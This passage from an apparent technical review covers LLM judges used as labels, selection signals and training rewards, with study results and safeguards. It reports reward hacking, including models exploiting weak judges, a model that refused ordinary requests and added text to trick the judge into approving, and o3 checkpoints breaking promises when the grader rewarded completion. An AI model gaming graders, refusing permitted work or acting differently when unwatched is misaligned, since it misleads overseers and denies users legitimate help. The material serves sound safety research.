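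5. **The team fixed the weights in advance.** Equal weights count as a choice too. If the weights come from data, those data should not include the items in the final comparison, and the team should also decide beforehand what to do with unreadable replies and when to exclude a judge.

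## When is it justified to use scores as labels, selection signals or rewards?

When scores serve as labels, selection signals or rewards, each one determines whether an answer enters a training set, whether a user sees it, or whether a model learns to write more like it. Random errors therefore don't cancel as they do when scores are averaged to rank systems. Systematic errors do more damage, because choosing the highest-scoring answers favours those the judge overrates, and training makes a model produce more of them.

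### Labels

A judge can produce good labels on one set of answers and bad labels on another, even if its error rates are the same on both. The judge in Schultzberg's customer-support example accepts 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. Suppose a team trains a model on every reply this judge accepts.

| Good replies in the set | Good and accepted | Bad and accepted | Good share of the kept replies |
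|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 56.7% | 1.9% | 97% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 67% |

On the harder set, a third of the training examples have the wrong label. A team therefore needs trusted labels on items as difficult as those the judge will label.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for labelling mathematical proofs, whose errors can be hard to find. Experts first scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a judge, the verifier, on those scores. A second model, the meta-verifier, checked whether the faults the verifier reported were real. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

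In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human annotation entirely, after quality checks showed that they aligned well with expert judgements. Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and the procedure relies on this. If the verifier misses a fault in every analysis, the procedure can't catch it, and the proof gets full marks.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

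In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter. The usual check, a correlation across all answers to all prompts, can hide a judge's failure to detect them, as in this invented example with two answers per prompt:

| Prompt | True quality of A and B | Judge's scores for A and B | Judge picks |
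|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 and 8 | 8 and 9 | B |
| Medium | 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | A |
| Hard | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 | B |

Across the six answers, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.92, because answers to the easy prompt get high scores and answers to the hard one get low scores. But between two answers to the same prompt, the judge always scores the worse one higher.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from similar Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared the judge's picks with stored reference scores, using a measure called recovery:

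$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of judge's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}$$

Recovery was only 21.0% (interval 18.9% to 23.3%), although the overall correlation was 0.47. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice. The correlation within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

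Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery. When separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge nearly always picked one answer, and it was right 78.5% of the time. But when choosing among four answers on a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

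Landesberg argues that coarse scores are not the whole explanation, because rounding the scores to 20 levels left recovery unchanged, but this test is weak because the original scores had only about 20 levels. The wide variation in within-prompt correlation between judges is better evidence that the judge matters too. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, compared with 0.23 and 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project as given, so these figures measure agreement with those scores, which may differ from true quality.

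Two common ways to raise a judge's overall correlation don't improve selection. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at choosing among similar answers. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because the same answer still scores highest.

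### Why an inaccurate score can still train a model

Most of the training experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, typically 8 or 16, and the judge gives answer *i* a reward *R*<sub>i</sub>. The advantage of that answer is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

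Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. As in best-of-N selection, the part of a score that reflects the prompt's difficulty cancels out, even when it is accurate. The judge's severity also cancels out, so scoring every answer 30 points too low trains the model exactly as accurate scoring would. If all the answers in a group tie, the model learns nothing from them.

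Ties may explain a result in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each criterion of a rubric either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings matched the reference labels less often than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Yet the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, and they left fewer ties within groups. With a weaker judge included, ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons, not far from the eight expected by chance. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained models and also had one of three votes on the reference labels, so the measures of judge accuracy and model quality share some of its errors.

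The strongest evidence that judge scores can work as rewards comes from experiments in which people assessed the results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. They extracted research goals and grading rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. The grader saw the rubric but the model being trained did not, which made grading easier than writing. In a study using 225 hours of expert time, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. For goals from medical papers and new preprints, the evidence comes from a jury of LLMs, which scored the trained model's plans 12% to 22% higher in relative terms.

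Goel and colleagues argue that the grader's scores can be imperfect as long as they are "directionally correct for training". In early experiments the plans became much longer, so the team closed this loophole by limiting the length of the final plan and penalising violations.

Shao and colleagues used their proof verifier as a reward and retrained it as the proof-writing model improved, so it learned from newer, subtler errors. Experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The verification process also selected and refined proofs at test time, so these results support using the verifier as a reward and a selection signal together.

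A smaller test on everyday requests supports the same conclusion. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority vote of non-expert human annotators favored the judge-trained model in 50.7% of blinded comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties.

### When the judge's score and the correct answers diverge

In mathematics, a judge's scores can be checked against correct answers throughout training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using scores from a weaker, frozen judge that never saw the correct answers. Accuracy on new questions rose from slightly below 66.7% to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when correct answers served as the reward. Training on the judge's scores therefore achieved over half the gain from training on correct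 answers. With further training, the judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

A team without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Scoring answers to new questions with the same judge doesn't solve this, because a way of fooling the judge can work on those too. In this experiment, the gap between training and validation reward was smaller with the judge than with correct answers.

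Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to criticise its own solutions and showing the judge a short critique with each one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. The critiques needed a word limit because, without one, the model learned to exploit the judge through longer critiques, which persuaded it almost every time.

The judge's initial quality affects how far the exploitation goes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against judges of different sizes. The table gives results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model over 150 training steps. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one.

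| Judge | AUC before training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The 7B judge separated right from wrong solutions fairly well at the start, but it could still be exploited. It accepted 16% of wrong solutions in fresh samples before training and 47% late in training. The judge stayed the same throughout, so the increase came from changes in the wrong solutions. It accepted one wrong solution from a larger trained model in which every step is correct except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

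The judge may not have caused the flat accuracy in the last row, because rewarding correct answers produced no detectable gain for this model either. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge produced a clear gain. These models are tiny by current standards, so the Gemini experiment is probably a better guide to what a capable model can learn before it starts to exploit its judge.

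### The gap grows during training

For open-ended tasks, the usual reward is the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge considers satisfied. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

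A constant difference in severity can't explain why one score rises while the other falls, but the stronger judge's own errors may have changed as the answers did. Yang and colleagues also found that leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step partly helped. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, but the score still fell at least 16 points from its peak.

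Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the model was learning between consecutive checkpoints. They counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger judges.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
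| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weaker judge, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, while the model trained with the weaker judge had lost a quarter of its gain.

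### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the stronger judge. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, with little penalty for adding false or irrelevant material.

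*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates this problem by using one judge for two sets of criteria. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate physician-written criteria, which cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria.

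The loss was partly due to how the reward combined the criteria. In a weighted sum, a model can miss the need for an emergency referral and make up the points with easy advice. Grouping the same criteria and requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version of this method raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

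The same training recipe gave better results in writing and dialogue. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model in nearly all writing comparisons and in more than half of dialogue comparisons. In science, whether the training appears to have worked depends entirely on the judge, since one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%.

### A held-out judge can be fooled as well

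A judge that takes no part in training can still share the training judge's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, used their scores as rewards, and had GPT-OSS-120B evaluate the resulting models. Two of these judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well (Krippendorff's alpha about 0.90 and 0.89). The first used a rubric and scored without reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the model trained on it fell. But the second reasoned before scoring, and GPT-OSS-120B rated the models trained on it very highly.

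When the team read the outputs of one such model, they found that it refused ordinary requests and then added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. Neither high agreement before training nor a good score from two held-out judges revealed the failure.

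### Models that respond to the grader

Training may also increase a model's reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is any automated process that scores the model, including LLM judges. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions.

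To tell them apart, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete a coding task. The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

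| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. Similarly, training that taught another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

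The o3 result comes from one training run and doesn't show that LLM judges cause more reward-seeking than other graders do. But it does weaken the evidence from any later evaluation, because a model that has learned to do what graders reward may score well on a held-out test because it recognises the test, and behave differently when it believes nobody is grading.

### Conditions for supervisory use

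Before using a judge for selection or training, a team should test it on several answers per prompt, generated by the model it will supervise. The team should report how often the judge's scores tie and, using trusted labels, the within-prompt correlation and the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieves. In Landesberg's data, a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 corresponded to roughly half of the possible gain from choosing among four answers, though this relationship may differ on other tasks. For labelling, the team should instead measure the share of wrong labels among the items it will keep.

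The preferred answer should also stay the same with another acceptable prompt and with another capable judge, apart from the variation seen when the same scoring is repeated. If it changes more than that, the direction of training depends on the choice of channel, as it would with the reversed gains Zhang and Li found for an agent's steps. Such pairs need a human label, or the team can leave them out.

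A team has to keep at least one instrument out of training, and its criteria and judge should both differ from those of the reward. *Health-SCORE* (2026), for example, evaluates trained models with rubrics that physicians wrote separately. A second LLM judge is a weak safeguard on its own because judges from different companies share many errors. Checking outputs against correct answers, where they exist, and having people read a random sample provide more independent evidence. A team can also test its safeguards by planting a known bias in the judge, as the testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, and checking whether the safeguards detect a model exploiting it.

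Validation has to continue because the answers change. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three annotators rated 150 responses from 11 models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The evaluation judge agreed with the annotators (alpha 0.786) nearly as well as they agreed with each other (alpha 0.807), but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. The study therefore used the judge's scores to track changes in harm rather than to measure its absolute level.

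When frequent checks by people or stronger judges are too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric, relative to the probability with it. In all four of their main runs, this relative probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the signal can't reveal an incomplete rubric. In the run with the stronger judge on medical questions, it kept improving while judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

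The pattern of scores during training suggests what to do next:

| Training score | Held-out evidence | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises on all instruments | The answers are improving | Continue and keep sampling |
| Rises | Falls when a stronger judge applies the same rubric | The model exploits the judge's errors | Return to an earlier checkpoint and improve the judge |
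| Rises | Rises under the rubric but falls with people or other criteria | The rubric omits something important | Revise the criteria or how the reward combines them |
| Flat | Flat | Ties, or tasks that are too hard | Check how often whole groups get the same reward |

Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score is a form of selection, so the final evaluation needs prompts and human labels that were not used to make that choice.
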